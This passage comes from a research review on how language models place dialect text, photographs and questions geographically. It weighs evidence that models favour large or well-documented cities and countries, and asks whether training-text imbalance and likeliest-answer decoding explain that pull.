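Tests on written dialect are mostly about countries. The largest recent one, *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models on American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Language models wrote conversations in American English between a user and an assistant, then converted the vocabulary, spelling and grammar to each of the other varieties. Native speakers, most of them linguists, had checked the conversion rules.

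Each model read a conversation and picked a variety from a list. Because the same conversation exists in all nine versions, the model has to rely on differences such as *parking lot* and *car park*, *color* and *colour*, or "Sarah and I" and "Sarah and meself", rather than on a mention of Lagos or a payment in rupees.

The best models were right about 70 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, they often labelled Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. None of the 17 models reached 40 per cent accuracy on Canadian English.

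| Model | Canadian text labelled Canadian | Canadian text labelled American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

Canadian English shares much of its vocabulary with American English and much of its spelling with British English, so some confusion is inevitable. Oh and colleagues allowed for this by accepting more than one answer when every feature of a conversation fitted several varieties, so overlap probably does not explain all of Qwen3-235B's 69 per cent.

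Ambiguity did distort the results in another way. Smaller models scored higher on short conversations than on long ones, even though long ones contain more clues. A short conversation often fits several varieties, including American or British English, so a model that habitually guesses one of those two is often right. By the eighth turn, the clues usually leave only one correct answer, so the same guess is less often right.

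Oh and colleagues compared the models with a rule that always answers "British". On conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored below this rule. Two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored about five percentage points below it. On a badly balanced test, a default answer can therefore score fairly well and can even beat a model that uses the evidence.

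Training showed that the conversations, like the Hindi recordings, contained usable evidence of the dialect. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on similar conversations, leaving out the words they had built the test conversations around. Its accuracy on the shortest conversations rose from about 30 per cent to about 90 per cent. They also tested a version of the model on real text from the International Corpus of English, after removing passages that gave away the country through place names or currencies, and its accuracy across six varieties rose from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent. The smaller gain on real text suggests that the model had partly learned the conversion rules, which real writers follow much less consistently.

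This bias favours two well-documented national varieties, but it does not imply a bias towards their capitals, since a model that labels an Irish conversation "British" has not placed the writer in London. The Scottish conversations come closest to testing how models handle places within a country, but they raise the same difficulty as the Kansai speaker whom a model places in Osaka. Scotland is part of Britain, so "British" is too broad for a Scottish conversation without being entirely wrong.

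### States of Brazil and regions of Portugal

In an older study limited to Brazil, *Performance in a Dialectal Profiling Task of LLMs*, Freitag and de Gois (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Sabiá-2, a model trained on Brazilian Portuguese. In June 2024 they asked each model to write a short Facebook profile for a T-shirt shop in the language of each of the country's 27 states, counting the Federal District. They replaced place names in the 108 texts with a placeholder and asked the models which state each text was aimed at.

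The models most often named no state. Sabiá-2 failed to identify a state in 91 per cent of cases and Gemini in 88 per cent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were right in just over 20 per cent. When the prompt also listed the kinds of clue that experts had relied on, such as pronouns and verb endings, the models identified slightly fewer states, though the change was not statistically significant.

No large state accounted for most of the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 named Minas Gerais most often, 9 and 4 per cent of the time respectively, and Sabiá-2 named São Paulo, the most populous state, 5 per cent of the time. The models often gave no location, which may have hidden a default. The Hindi test required coordinates every time, whereas Freitag and de Gois's prompt allowed a model to reply that it could not tell, so some of the difference between the two results could come from the format of the question.

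Three specialists in dialect grammar also did poorly on the same task. Freitag and de Gois measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. The experts scored 0.31 with one another and 0.13 with the intended states. The models' overall score was 0.15, and GPT-4o's was 0.21.

The low expert scores limit what the study can show about bias. A model wrote each text, so the "correct" state was the one named in the request, whether or not people there talk that way. If three specialists could not identify the state, the text may have contained no clues for a model to use. The Hindi clips, by contrast, come from real speakers in known places, and the probes detected at least some of the difference between them.

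GPT-4o's explanations for two texts interpreted *nóis*, a non-standard form of the word for "we", differently. In one, the model treated it as a mark of urban speech and chose São Paulo, adding that the features were especially typical of the state capital and the metropolitan areas. The other text also contained *visse*, a tag that people associate with Pernambuco in the north-east, and there the model treated *nóis* as regional and chose Pernambuco. Freitag and de Gois note that Brazilians also judge such forms differently depending on who uses them.

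Newer models appear to know far more about regional Portuguese, judging by Vieira and colleagues' test questions on European Portuguese. The Language Variety category has 100 questions, including some about words from the North, the Centre, Trás-os-Montes, the Alentejo, the Algarve, Madeira and the Azores. GPT-5 scored 98.3 out of 100 in this category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5. The best open model in the comparison, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 52.8, and Vieira and colleagues report that the open models sometimes invented regional terms.

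The category also includes questions on distinguishing European from Brazilian Portuguese and converting between them, and regional words have no separate score. But GPT-5 lost so few points that it cannot have done very badly on the regional-word questions unless there were only a handful. If they made up a quarter of the category, for example, and accounted for every point GPT-5 lost, its score on them would be about 93.

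The scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. In trials, the grading set-up that Vieira and colleagues chose gave scores that differed from those of human experts by nearly half a point on average. Their results make it plausible that the strongest models of 2025 could place many Portuguese regionalisms correctly. But they did not count how often a wrong answer named Lisbon, so the results do not show what those models did when they were unsure.

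### Chinese regional words and their meanings

A model can also notice that a word is regional and still misunderstand it. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In Singapore and Malaysia, *tī qiú*, literally "kick a ball", can mean the chocolate drink Milo. A model had to recognise that someone ordering it in a coffee shop wanted Milo.

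The models averaged 60.9 per cent on questions from Taiwan and 58.1 per cent on those from the mainland, but only 31.5 per cent on those from Singapore. People scored between 78 and 86 per cent in all five regions. Even GPT-5.1, the best model on the Singapore questions, scored only 57.7 per cent on them, compared with 81.0 per cent on the mainland questions.

Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the region of each question from its surface features and vocabulary. It was right in 94.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing among five regions, so written text can contain strong evidence of region even without pronunciation. The researchers did not ask the language models where the expressions came from.

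The figure probably overstates how much of that evidence is dialect. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, and the other three regions mostly use simplified ones, so the script alone rules out several answers. A small team wrote the questions for each region, and the published examples introduce the choices with a different stock phrase in each region. A classifier could identify the region from those phrases without using the regional word. The five regions are also much larger and more distinct from one another than neighbouring provinces or towns are.

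Zheng and colleagues' further analysis of three of the models suggests where the mistakes arise. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each token as it processes a text. In GLM-4, a Chinese model, regional words from Singapore received more attention than those from Taiwan. Yet the model gave the correct answer an average probability of only 7 per cent for Singapore, compared with 34 per cent for Taiwan. The model therefore probably did not simply overlook the Singaporean words, although high attention does not prove that it understood them.

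In one case, GLM-4 correctly interpreted *zuògōng* as "to work", its usual sense in Singapore and Malaysia, but then accepted a reply about handicrafts, which fits "workmanship", the sense more typical of the mainland. When Zheng and colleagues told five models to answer as experts on the region, accuracy rose in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, with average gains of one to four percentage points per region. The models apparently had some knowledge that the original prompt had not brought out.

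This loosely resembles the Hindi result, in which the models' answers did not reflect evidence in their transcripts. But choosing a word's meaning and naming where it is used are different tasks. A model may correctly choose "Milo" as a meaning of *tī qiú* but fail to name where people use the term that way.

### Why the text tests do not reveal capital-city answers

None of these tests on text counts how often a model names the capital for an expression from somewhere else. No published test in any language appears to ask models for the town or province where people use a written expression and report the share of wrong answers that name the capital. Capital-city bias in answers about dialect text is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it directly.

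Freitag and de Gois deleted city names from the models' replies before analysis and kept only the states. This was reasonable for a study of states, but "the city of São Paulo" and "the interior of São Paulo state" would look like the same answer in the results.

Arabic is a clearer example because some collections of Arabic dialect text use the names of capital cities as labels. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a dialect test built from such collections. Its developers replaced every label that was a capital, another location or a country with the name of a dialect, then had the model choose between the correct dialect and four others picked at random. This made the collections easier to combine, but it also meant that the test could not be used to detect a preference for capitals. A model could correctly label a sentence from a village in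 Upper Egypt as "Egyptian" even if it would have placed the speaker in Cairo.

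## The pull of large or well-documented places in other questions

Language models also lean towards large or famous places in questions that don't involve dialect. In some tests, a model has to name a city from a photograph or a set of distances, so researchers can count how often it wrongly names a large one. Other tests compare a model's accuracy on facts about large and small places, but don't show which place it would name when uncertain. In others, the question leaves out the place, and researchers record which country or region the model defaults to, but seldom which city.

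### Naming a city from photographs or distances

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested four models on street photographs. They took the ten most populous cities in each of six countries and collected ten Google Street View images from each city. The prompt asked for the continent, country, city and street, and listed clues to consider, such as vegetation, licence plates, shops and the position of the sun. Each model answered three times per image, so it gave 300 answers per country.

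Lagos was the right answer for 10 per cent of the Nigerian images, but GPT-4o named it in 131 of 300 answers (43.7 per cent). It never named some smaller cities, such as Nnewi and Uyo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro named São Paulo in 60.3 per cent of its answers for Brazil. The over-prediction ratio, which is the share of answers naming a place divided by the share of test items that belong to it, is 4.4 for Lagos and 6.0 for São Paulo.

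Both models usually recognised the country. Gemini placed 96 per cent of the Brazilian images in Brazil but only 21 per cent in the right city, while GPT-4o named the right city for 48 per cent of the same images. The photographs therefore contained evidence about the city that Gemini failed to use, much as the Hindi clips contained evidence that the probes could find.

The ratios would be lower if each city had supplied images in proportion to its population. São Paulo has about a third of the people in Brazil's ten largest cities, so it would have supplied about a third of the images instead of a tenth. Gemini's 60 per cent is still well above a third. GPT-4o did much better with the same images, which is stronger evidence of a fault.

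Moscow dominated the answers for Russia, and Mumbai those for India. The answers for Australia and the United States were more balanced, though the models still favoured Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and New York. Moscow is the only national capital among these cities. For Brazil, the models preferred São Paulo to the capital, Brasília, although the test included images of both.

The preference for Mumbai differs from the New Delhi answers to Hindi speech, but the two results are compatible because Mumbai lies outside the Hindi belt and is a poor guess for a Hindi speaker. They suggest that a model's default city depends on the clues in the question, not only on the country.

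In a second test, on 60 of the world's largest cities, the four models were right 52 per cent of the time on average for cities with more than 10 million people and 39 per cent for the others. The habit of naming big cities could produce this gap even if the models recognise the largest cities no better than the others, because a model that labels every Nigerian street "Lagos" will be right about every street in Lagos.

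The same problem affects another test, in which Huang and colleagues showed two of the models pictures of Chinatowns. GPT-4o identified the city for 87 to 100 per cent of the pictures from Bangkok, Lima, London, New York and Sydney, and for 57 per cent of those from Johannesburg. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models use subtle clues, since the obvious ones point to China. But each of the six is the largest or nearly the largest city in its country, so a model could have worked out the country and then guessed one of its biggest cities.

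Huang and colleagues tested only large cities within each country and did not accept "unknown" as an answer, so their results cannot show how often a model would confuse a village with a city, or how often it would answer "unknown" if allowed to. The models date from 2024. The bias was weaker in the more accurate models, and it may be weaker still in newer ones. The least accurate model, LLaVA, treated São Paulo, Mumbai, Lagos, Moscow and New York almost as stand-ins for their countries.

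An older experiment separates size from capital status more clearly because it concerns Turkey, where Istanbul is far larger than the capital, Ankara. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on examples that gave the distance or direction between known cities and a place identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". They then asked the model which city the code name stood for. No single example was enough to identify the city, so the model had to combine information from many.

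When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered "Istanbul", even when the training examples included distances to other cities in Turkey. The model could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul (roughly 350 kilometres), but it had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. It could therefore use distances precisely enough to tell two prominent cities apart, but failed when one was much less prominent than the other.

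Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior for well-known cities. They mention it only to explain why they chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos for their main experiment, and they give no figures for Ankara. This is a single remark about a model now several generations old, but it counts against the idea that models are biased toward capitals as such, since the capital was the right answer and the model missed it.

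### How much models know about small places

A model with little information about a small town probably can't tell users which words people use there. Planetizen's *ChatGPT Shows Limited Knowledge in Sparsely Populated Areas* (2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT's information about environmental justice (who bears the burden of pollution) in individual counties. Fewer than 1 per cent of people in California and Delaware lived in a county for which ChatGPT had no specific information, compared with more than 90 per cent in Idaho and New Hampshire.

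Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, measured the effect of size across all 384 US metropolitan areas. They asked five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, to estimate driving times between two points, a named employer's headcount in the area, and salaries for nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers. All five models tended to make larger errors for smaller places.

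| GPT-4's average error | Ten largest areas | Ten smallest areas |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 13% | 23% |
| Staff at a named employer | 69% | 244% |
| Driving times | 57% | 233% |

The table compares extremes, but across all 384 areas the effect was much weaker. Population, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's salary errors, 10 per cent for employers and 4 per cent for driving times.

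Percentages also exaggerate errors about small numbers. Guessing 2,000 staff for an employer that has 500 is an error of 300 per cent, while guessing 500 for an employer that has 2,000 is an error of only 75 per cent. Employers in small areas tend to have fewer staff, so some of the gap in the second row may come from the arithmetic. Salaries vary much less with the size of the area, so the first row is the fairest comparison, and it has the smallest gap.

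Campanella and van der Goot found that the models were less accurate about small places, but they did not report whether the estimates were too high or too low. Consistent overestimates for small areas would suggest that the models were treating every place like a large city, but the results don't show whether this happened.

More recently, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) complicated even that conclusion in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* They tested models on more than 12,000 questions about American localities, drawn from census data, local news and social media. On questions from the news, models did better for urban areas and gave thinner answers about rural ones. On questions from social media, models did worse for urban areas, which Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute to the slang and complicated conversations of densely populated places. They conclude that rural places suffer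 from a "poverty of data" and well-documented cities from a "poverty of precision".

*LocalBench* (2025), by Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, tested language models on equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural counties. Some questions asked about census figures such as median household income. OpenAI's o3 model wrote others from local newspaper articles and threads in local Reddit forums, each with a single factual answer. The best of 13 models answered 57 per cent of the news and forum questions correctly, and none got more than 16 per cent of the numerical questions right. These scores combine urban and rural counties, so they do not show where the models did better.

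The lower scores for cities on social media may partly reflect harder questions. A thread in a big city's forum may be about one of thousands of cafés, while a thread about a small county may be about the only one there. Even so, this result is more relevant to dialect than the others in this group, because people use local words more in forums than in newspapers. It suggests that a model could name a large city too often and still be bad at recognising the expressions people use there.

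### The place a model assumes when none is named

When a question does not specify a country, models often include the answer for the United States, even if the question is in a language that few Americans speak. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this in their test on facts such as emergency numbers and drinking ages, along with the balance between countries that share a language. Across 11 languages other than English, 50 per cent of the models' responses included the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26 percentage points of that, since other countries sometimes have the same rule. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

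In 17.5 per cent of responses, a model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 6.5 per cent, the model gave only the American answer. For example, a model that was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave a date in 1787.

The additions became more common after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this stage and found that it increased the American bias but reduced the imbalance between countries sharing a language. They attribute both changes to assistants listing more answers, which makes them more likely to mention small countries but also more likely to add the United States. The number of answers correlated strongly with the American bias (0.95) but less with the reduced imbalance (0.47), and the latter correlation was not statistically significant.

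Among countries that share a language, the number of speakers explained less than half of the variation in how often each country came up. France, like Spain, came up too often, while Haiti, Congo and Mali came up too rarely. But Australia and New Zealand, which are rich and well documented, fell below an equal share in English, so wealth and documentation were not enough on their own.

The imbalance was greatest on questions about leisure and culture, where the American default was small. These questions are the most similar to ones about dialect, though they concern countries rather than cities.

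#### Regions of India

A similar preference can appear within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five Indian regions about everyday customs, such as the usual gift for new parents. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five people agreed. On 79 questions, three or more regions had different answers. The researchers turned these into multiple-choice questions that did not mention a region and asked eight models each question 30 times, shuffling the options.

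A model with no preference would have chosen each region's custom about 20 per cent of the time. All eight models chose Central India's more often, at 1.25 to 1.46 times the expected rate, followed by North India's at 1.14 to 1.32 times. Customs from the East and West were chosen less often than expected, with West India lowest at about 0.73 times that rate.

Madhusudan and colleagues point mainly to the amount of Hindi text online to explain this order, since Hindi is the main language of both favoured regions. The locations of the capital and the largest city don't explain it, because New Delhi is in the North, which came second, and Mumbai is in the West, which came last. Population may or may not explain the order, because Central India is either one of the largest regions or one of the smallest, depending on whether it includes Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state.

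Greater knowledge of the preferred regions does not seem to explain the preference. When the question named a region, the models' accuracy differed by only three to five percentage points between regions. Overall, they gave a fully correct answer only 13 to 21 per cent of the time, so they knew few precise details about any region.

These findings rest on a small sample. The statistical test gave very low p-values, which is possible with differences of this size only if it counted all 30 runs of each question separately. Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence, and neither are eight models' answers to the same 79 questions. A model may also choose an option because it sounds the most general, regardless of its region. The result is therefore suggestive but much weaker than the one for São Paulo.

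#### Provinces of Indonesia

An older Indonesian test shows that a province's population can be a poor guide to how well models answer questions about it. For *IndoCulture* (2024), Koto, Mahendra and colleagues recruited two people from each of 11 provinces to write questions about local customs. Each question asked for the right continuation of a sentence from three options. On questions about customs found in only one province, GPT-4 scored 89 per cent for Bali and 82 per cent for West Java, but 63 per cent for East Java.

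East Java has roughly nine times as many people as Bali and includes Surabaya, Indonesia's second-largest city. Koto and colleagues suggest that people have written a great deal about Bali because of tourism, and about West Java because it is close to Jakarta. Different people wrote the questions for each province, so East Java's may have been harder. However, GPT-4 scored 87 per cent on the East Java questions about customs shared with the rest of the country, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the local material.

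The prompt named the province, so these scores measure accuracy, not which province a model assumes by default. When the prompt named no place, GPT-4's overall score fell from 76 to 69 per cent. GPT-4 may have made some of the extra errors by assuming the wrong province, but Koto and colleagues did not report which provinces the wrong answers would have fitted.

#### Bengali and the word *taka*

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) report that a default can also survive when the prompt names the right country. They asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 maths problems and adapt them to the pupils' culture. The prompt for Bengali described a teacher in India, but the Bengali versions used *taka*, which the paper counts as the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of the 101 cases where they mentioned a currency. The Hindi versions always used rupees.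 One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

A default to Bangladesh would fit a pull towards population, since Bangladesh has more Bengali speakers than India, but the evidence for this default is doubtful. *Taka* is also the everyday Bengali word for the Indian rupee and appears in the Bengali text on Indian banknotes, so a teacher in Kolkata could use it in a maths problem without meaning Bangladeshi money. Bangladesh's anthem is also known in India, and is a song by Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Kolkata.

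Neither of the two people who labelled the data knew Bengali. They relied on Google Translate's translations back into English and consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases. Some of the 77 cases may still be real errors, for instance if a model used the Bangladeshi currency symbol, but the total does not show how many.

### Capitals, population or fame

The results so far allow a rough comparison of three explanations: that models favor capitals, places with many people, or the places people write about most. For the questions about countries, "population" in the table means the number of people who speak the question's language.

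| Result | Fits capitals | Fits population | Fits amount written |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi for Hindi speech | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Moscow for Russian streets | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Lagos and São Paulo for Nigerian and Brazilian streets | No | Yes | Probably |
| Istanbul in place of Ankara | No | Yes | Probably |
| American answers in other languages | Not tested | No | Probably |
| Better scores for Bali than for East Java | Not tested | No | Probably |
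| Central India's customs chosen most often | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Worse scores for cities on questions from social media | Not tested | No | No |

When a test separated the capital from the largest city, the models chose the largest city. New Delhi and Moscow are each both capital and largest city, so the models' choice of them is not evidence that being a capital has an effect beyond size. Population explains the choice of city within a country well, but not the American answers or the choice of Bali.

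The amount written about a place is consistent with more rows of the table than any other explanation, but none of these tests measured that amount. Each "probably" is a judgement about which places are famous, and such judgements are easy to fit to a result already seen. The lower scores for cities on social media are the clearest exception, since plenty is written about cities. The table omits the *taka* result because it may not be a default.

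If dialect questions follow the same pattern as questions about photographs and distances, a model that misplaces a Turkish or Brazilian expression should name Istanbul or São Paulo more often than Ankara or Brasília.

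## Why training text may favour the big city

The amount of text about each place can explain a big-city bias in answers about dialect only if several things are true. City residents have to write more online than other people. Dialect has to be rare in writing, and writers have to say where it comes from even more rarely. A model with little evidence about a word has to choose the place that occurs most often in similar text. Software that always picks the most likely answer then has to turn a slight preference into a fixed one. Any of these steps could fail, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

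### City residents write more online

The clearest figures concern American social media in the early 2010s. *A Tale of Cities* (Hecht and Stephens, 2014) compared the central counties of large metropolitan areas with the most rural counties, using posts from Twitter, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Foursquare, an app where users announce which café or shop they are in.

Hecht and Stephens assigned users to home counties because counting posts by location alone would have treated a San Franciscan's holiday tweets from Yosemite as rural. They defined home in two ways, first as the county where a person posted most, and second as any county where the person had posted on occasions at least ten days apart.

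| Central urban counties relative to the most rural, per resident | Home is where the person posted most | Home is anywhere with posts ten days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |
| All tweets by those users | 5.3 times | Not calculated |
| Flickr photos | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Foursquare users | 24.4 times | 8.7 times |

The number of Flickr users per resident was an exception, with no significant link to how urban a county was. Nine of the ten counties with the most Flickr users per resident contained national parks or similar attractions, so some tourists had probably been counted as locals.

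The district with the most residents in a metropolitan area can be underrepresented in tweets. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared tweets with population within the ten largest metropolitan areas of the United States. Around Atlanta, the most urban county had more than its share of tweets, as expected. Around New York, Brooklyn has the most residents but had less than its share, while Manhattan had more, perhaps because people tweet from work or on a night out.

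Pavalanathan and Eisenstein also resampled the tweets to match each county's population. In a pilot comparison, this barely changed the lists of words that set one metropolitan area apart from another. So a skew in who writes doesn't always distort which words a collection of text links with a place. But the counties around one city share much of their speech, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a skew between a capital and a distant dialect area.

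Language models train mostly on web pages, books and computer code, and only 1 to 3 per cent of tweets carried coordinates. Evidence about the training text is much coarser. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counts the names of ten large cities per region in a sample of one billion tokens from DCLM, an open collection of web text. The more often a region's cities appeared, the better a simple trend predicted models' results for that region, with a rank correlation of 0.8. The count covers only large cities, so it does not measure how much text concerns villages. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) finds the United States over-represented in collections of image captions, and Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often under-represented, but this comparison is only between countries.

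For a place-of-origin question, how often a city's name appears near a regional word should matter most, so the amount of text that city residents write may also be the wrong thing to count. A web page about regional expressions usually names the region, while few people explain that a word is typical of the capital. The capital could therefore be rare in sentences that link a dialect word to a place, even if it dominates text in general.

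### People seldom write dialect or say where it comes from

Those sentences may be very scarce. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, tested twelve open models on the dialect of Mainz, a German city of more than 200,000 people. They scanned a 1966 dictionary and extracted 2,351 dialect words, such as *Schimmes* (hunger) and *Rachebutzer* (a sour wine), with their meanings in Standard German.

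For each of 1,851 test words, the researchers told each model that the word came from the Mainz dialect and asked for a definition. In a second task, they gave the definition and asked for the word. They then tried to improve the results of Llama 3.3, the best model at definitions, by adding to the prompt either solved examples or a set of rules that another model had derived from 250 dictionary entries.

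| Test | Correct definition | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, average | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3, no help | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 with randomly chosen examples | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 with 50 similarly spelled examples | 9.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 with rules | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Twelve models on English words, average | 86.9% | 58.8% |

Only the similarly spelled examples and the rules produced a statistically significant gain, and only for definitions. Both suit words that are altered versions of standard ones. For instance, infinitives in the dialect end in *-ele* instead of *-en*, and a model can apply that pattern to an unfamiliar verb, but it can't use such a rule to work out that *Schimmes* means hunger.

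The scores may be slightly too high. The researchers also used Llama 3.3 to grade the definitions, and when they checked 50 that it had marked as right, they agreed with 46. On the other hand, the dictionary is 60 years old, and many of its words have fallen out of use. The test also left out the strongest commercial models. GPT-5's near-perfect score on Vieira and colleagues' questions about varieties of Portuguese suggests that some regional vocabulary is well documented online.

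Bui and colleagues attribute the poor results for German dialects to a shortage of text, since people mostly use dialect in speech. The Mainz dialect is well known because German television broadcasts carnival speeches in it every year, but people mainly hear it rather than read it. The researchers did not count how often the words occur in training text. They also named the dialect in every prompt, so the test does not show where a model would have placed the words. Still, a model that cannot define a word was probably trained on few sentences about it, including few that say where people use it.

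Mainz is itself a city and the capital of its state. A shortage of written dialect affects city dialects like Mainz's as well as village ones, so it can explain weak evidence but cannot by itself make a model prefer the city.

Even text that contains dialect seldom comes with a reliable location. In Pavalanathan and Eisenstein's collection, 1.24 per cent of tweets had coordinates. Twitter users could also describe their location in their profiles, but more than a third wrote something false or sarcastic there, according to research cited in *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (Mourad, Scholer and colleagues, 2019).

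When a text does reveal its origin, it is usually through names. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein sorted the words that best distinguished the ten metropolitan areas and found 185 names, such as those of teams and places, but only 24 non-standard words, such as *yinz*, a Pittsburgh form of plural "you". People do write regional forms online, younger people more than older ones, but a model in training encounters far more text that links a city with its football team than with its dialect.

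### What models do when the evidence is thin

Older models gave confident answers without evidence. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all far weaker than current ones. To isolate answers that a model reached by a shortcut rather than from memorised facts, they had each model complete sentences about invented people, towns and organisations. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most likely for at least five wordings of the same sentence.

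GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that two invented people, Serok Nuvrome and Balo Windhair, were citizens of Ukraine and Canada respectively. The sound of Nuvrome's name probably led to "Ukraine". "Canada" was also among the model's ten most likely continuations when the researchers replaced the name with "He" or "She", so the rest of the sentence was enough to suggest it. Saynova and colleagues illustrate the same shortcut with a model that answers "London" when asked where Adam Doe was born. "London" often follows "was born in" in training text, whoever the sentence is about.

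Shortcuts can also produce correct answers. GPT-2 XL answered 1,209 questions correctly in a popular set of factual tests, and Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of those answers probably came from shortcuts. A model may therefore correctly identify a word as coming from the capital without having learned anything about that word.

Guesses did not always favour a large city, however. GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", although the record label comes from Berlin, Germany's capital.

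Newer work suggests that associations still inflate scores on factual questions. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested small English and Persian models on questions with five answer options. A model trained on the full Persian text answered 62 per cent of the Persian questions correctly with random wrong options, but 47 per cent when the wrong options resembled the right one. For a question about a person's birthplace, similar options included other cities in the region that the person's name suggested. Similar options make any test harder, but the gap is what one would expect if the model had learned to associate Persian names with Iranian cities in general and not each person with the right city, though it does not show that the model would choose Tehran.

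A large enough imbalance in text would favour the capital even if a model weighed a word correctly. In the imaginary country described earlier, 60 per cent of people in one region and 2 per cent in the capital used a certain word, and the region was the more likely origin, at 75 per cent, based on the shares of speakers. Suppose that 85 per cent of the country's text comes from the capital and 1 per cent from the region, and that people write the word as often as they say it. Multiplying each place's share of the text by its rate of use gives 0.85 × 0.02, or 0.017, for the capital and 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006, for the region. The capital's probability is then 0.017 divided by 0.023, or about 74 per cent.

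People use the word as they did before, and the capital leads only because each of its residents writes 8.5 times as much as a resident of the region. The region led three to one among speakers, so the capital overtakes it once that ratio passes three.

The capital's probability rises further if people in the region also avoid the word in writing. If they write it half as often as they say it, while people in the capital write it as often as they say it, the capital's probability rises to 85 per cent. If everyone avoids it equally, the probabilities stay the same, but there is less evidence. An explicit statement of where people use the word could outweigh all of this, so it matters to the argument that such statements are scarce.

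### Picking the likeliest answer

As in the example of Cleveland and Akron, software that always picks the likeliest name gives that name every time, even when its lead is modest. The effect is strongest near the point where the other name becomes likelier. The table repeats the calculation for the imaginary country with different amounts of text per resident. The ratios from American social media only give a sense of scale, since they compare types of county, not a capital with a dialect area.

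| Text per resident, capital relative to region | Where the ratio comes from | Probability of the capital | Answer if software picks the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal writing | 25% | Region |
| 2.0 | Flickr photos | 40% | Region |
| 3.5 | Twitter users | 54% | Capital |
| 5.3 | Tweets | 64% | Capital |
| 8.5 | The example above | 74% | Capital |
| 24.4 | Foursquare users | 89% | Capital |

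Between the second and third rows, the capital's probability rises by 14 percentage points, but its share of the answers rises from none to all. In the second row, the capital's probability is already too high, but this moderate bias doesn't show in the answers because the capital is never the likeliest option. Always picking the likeliest answer therefore exaggerates any existing lead, including a lead for the right town, but does not create the preference for large cities.

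Training alone can have the same effect. If a model gives three places accurate probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, always naming the first is right 40 per cent of the time. Drawing places at random in those proportions is right only 34 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If developers reward a model only for correct answers, they push it towards naming the most likely place every time.

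A similar incentive exists for systems that locate Twitter users. Mourad and colleagues compared fifteen of them and found that always naming the most common place was still competitive when answers only had to be right at a coarse geographical level.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training for helpfulness narrows models' answers. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' comparison, this training strengthened the American default but reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language, apparently because assistants list more answers. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten models on 100 questions that force a choice between regions without giving a reason to prefer one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 kept choosing a region even when the question stated that the options were equivalent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B did so least. The paper suggests that later training may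 have reduced such choices, but it compares finished models that differ in many other ways. Neither comparison measured whether models' answers to dialect questions became less varied.

### Spanish words in 21 countries

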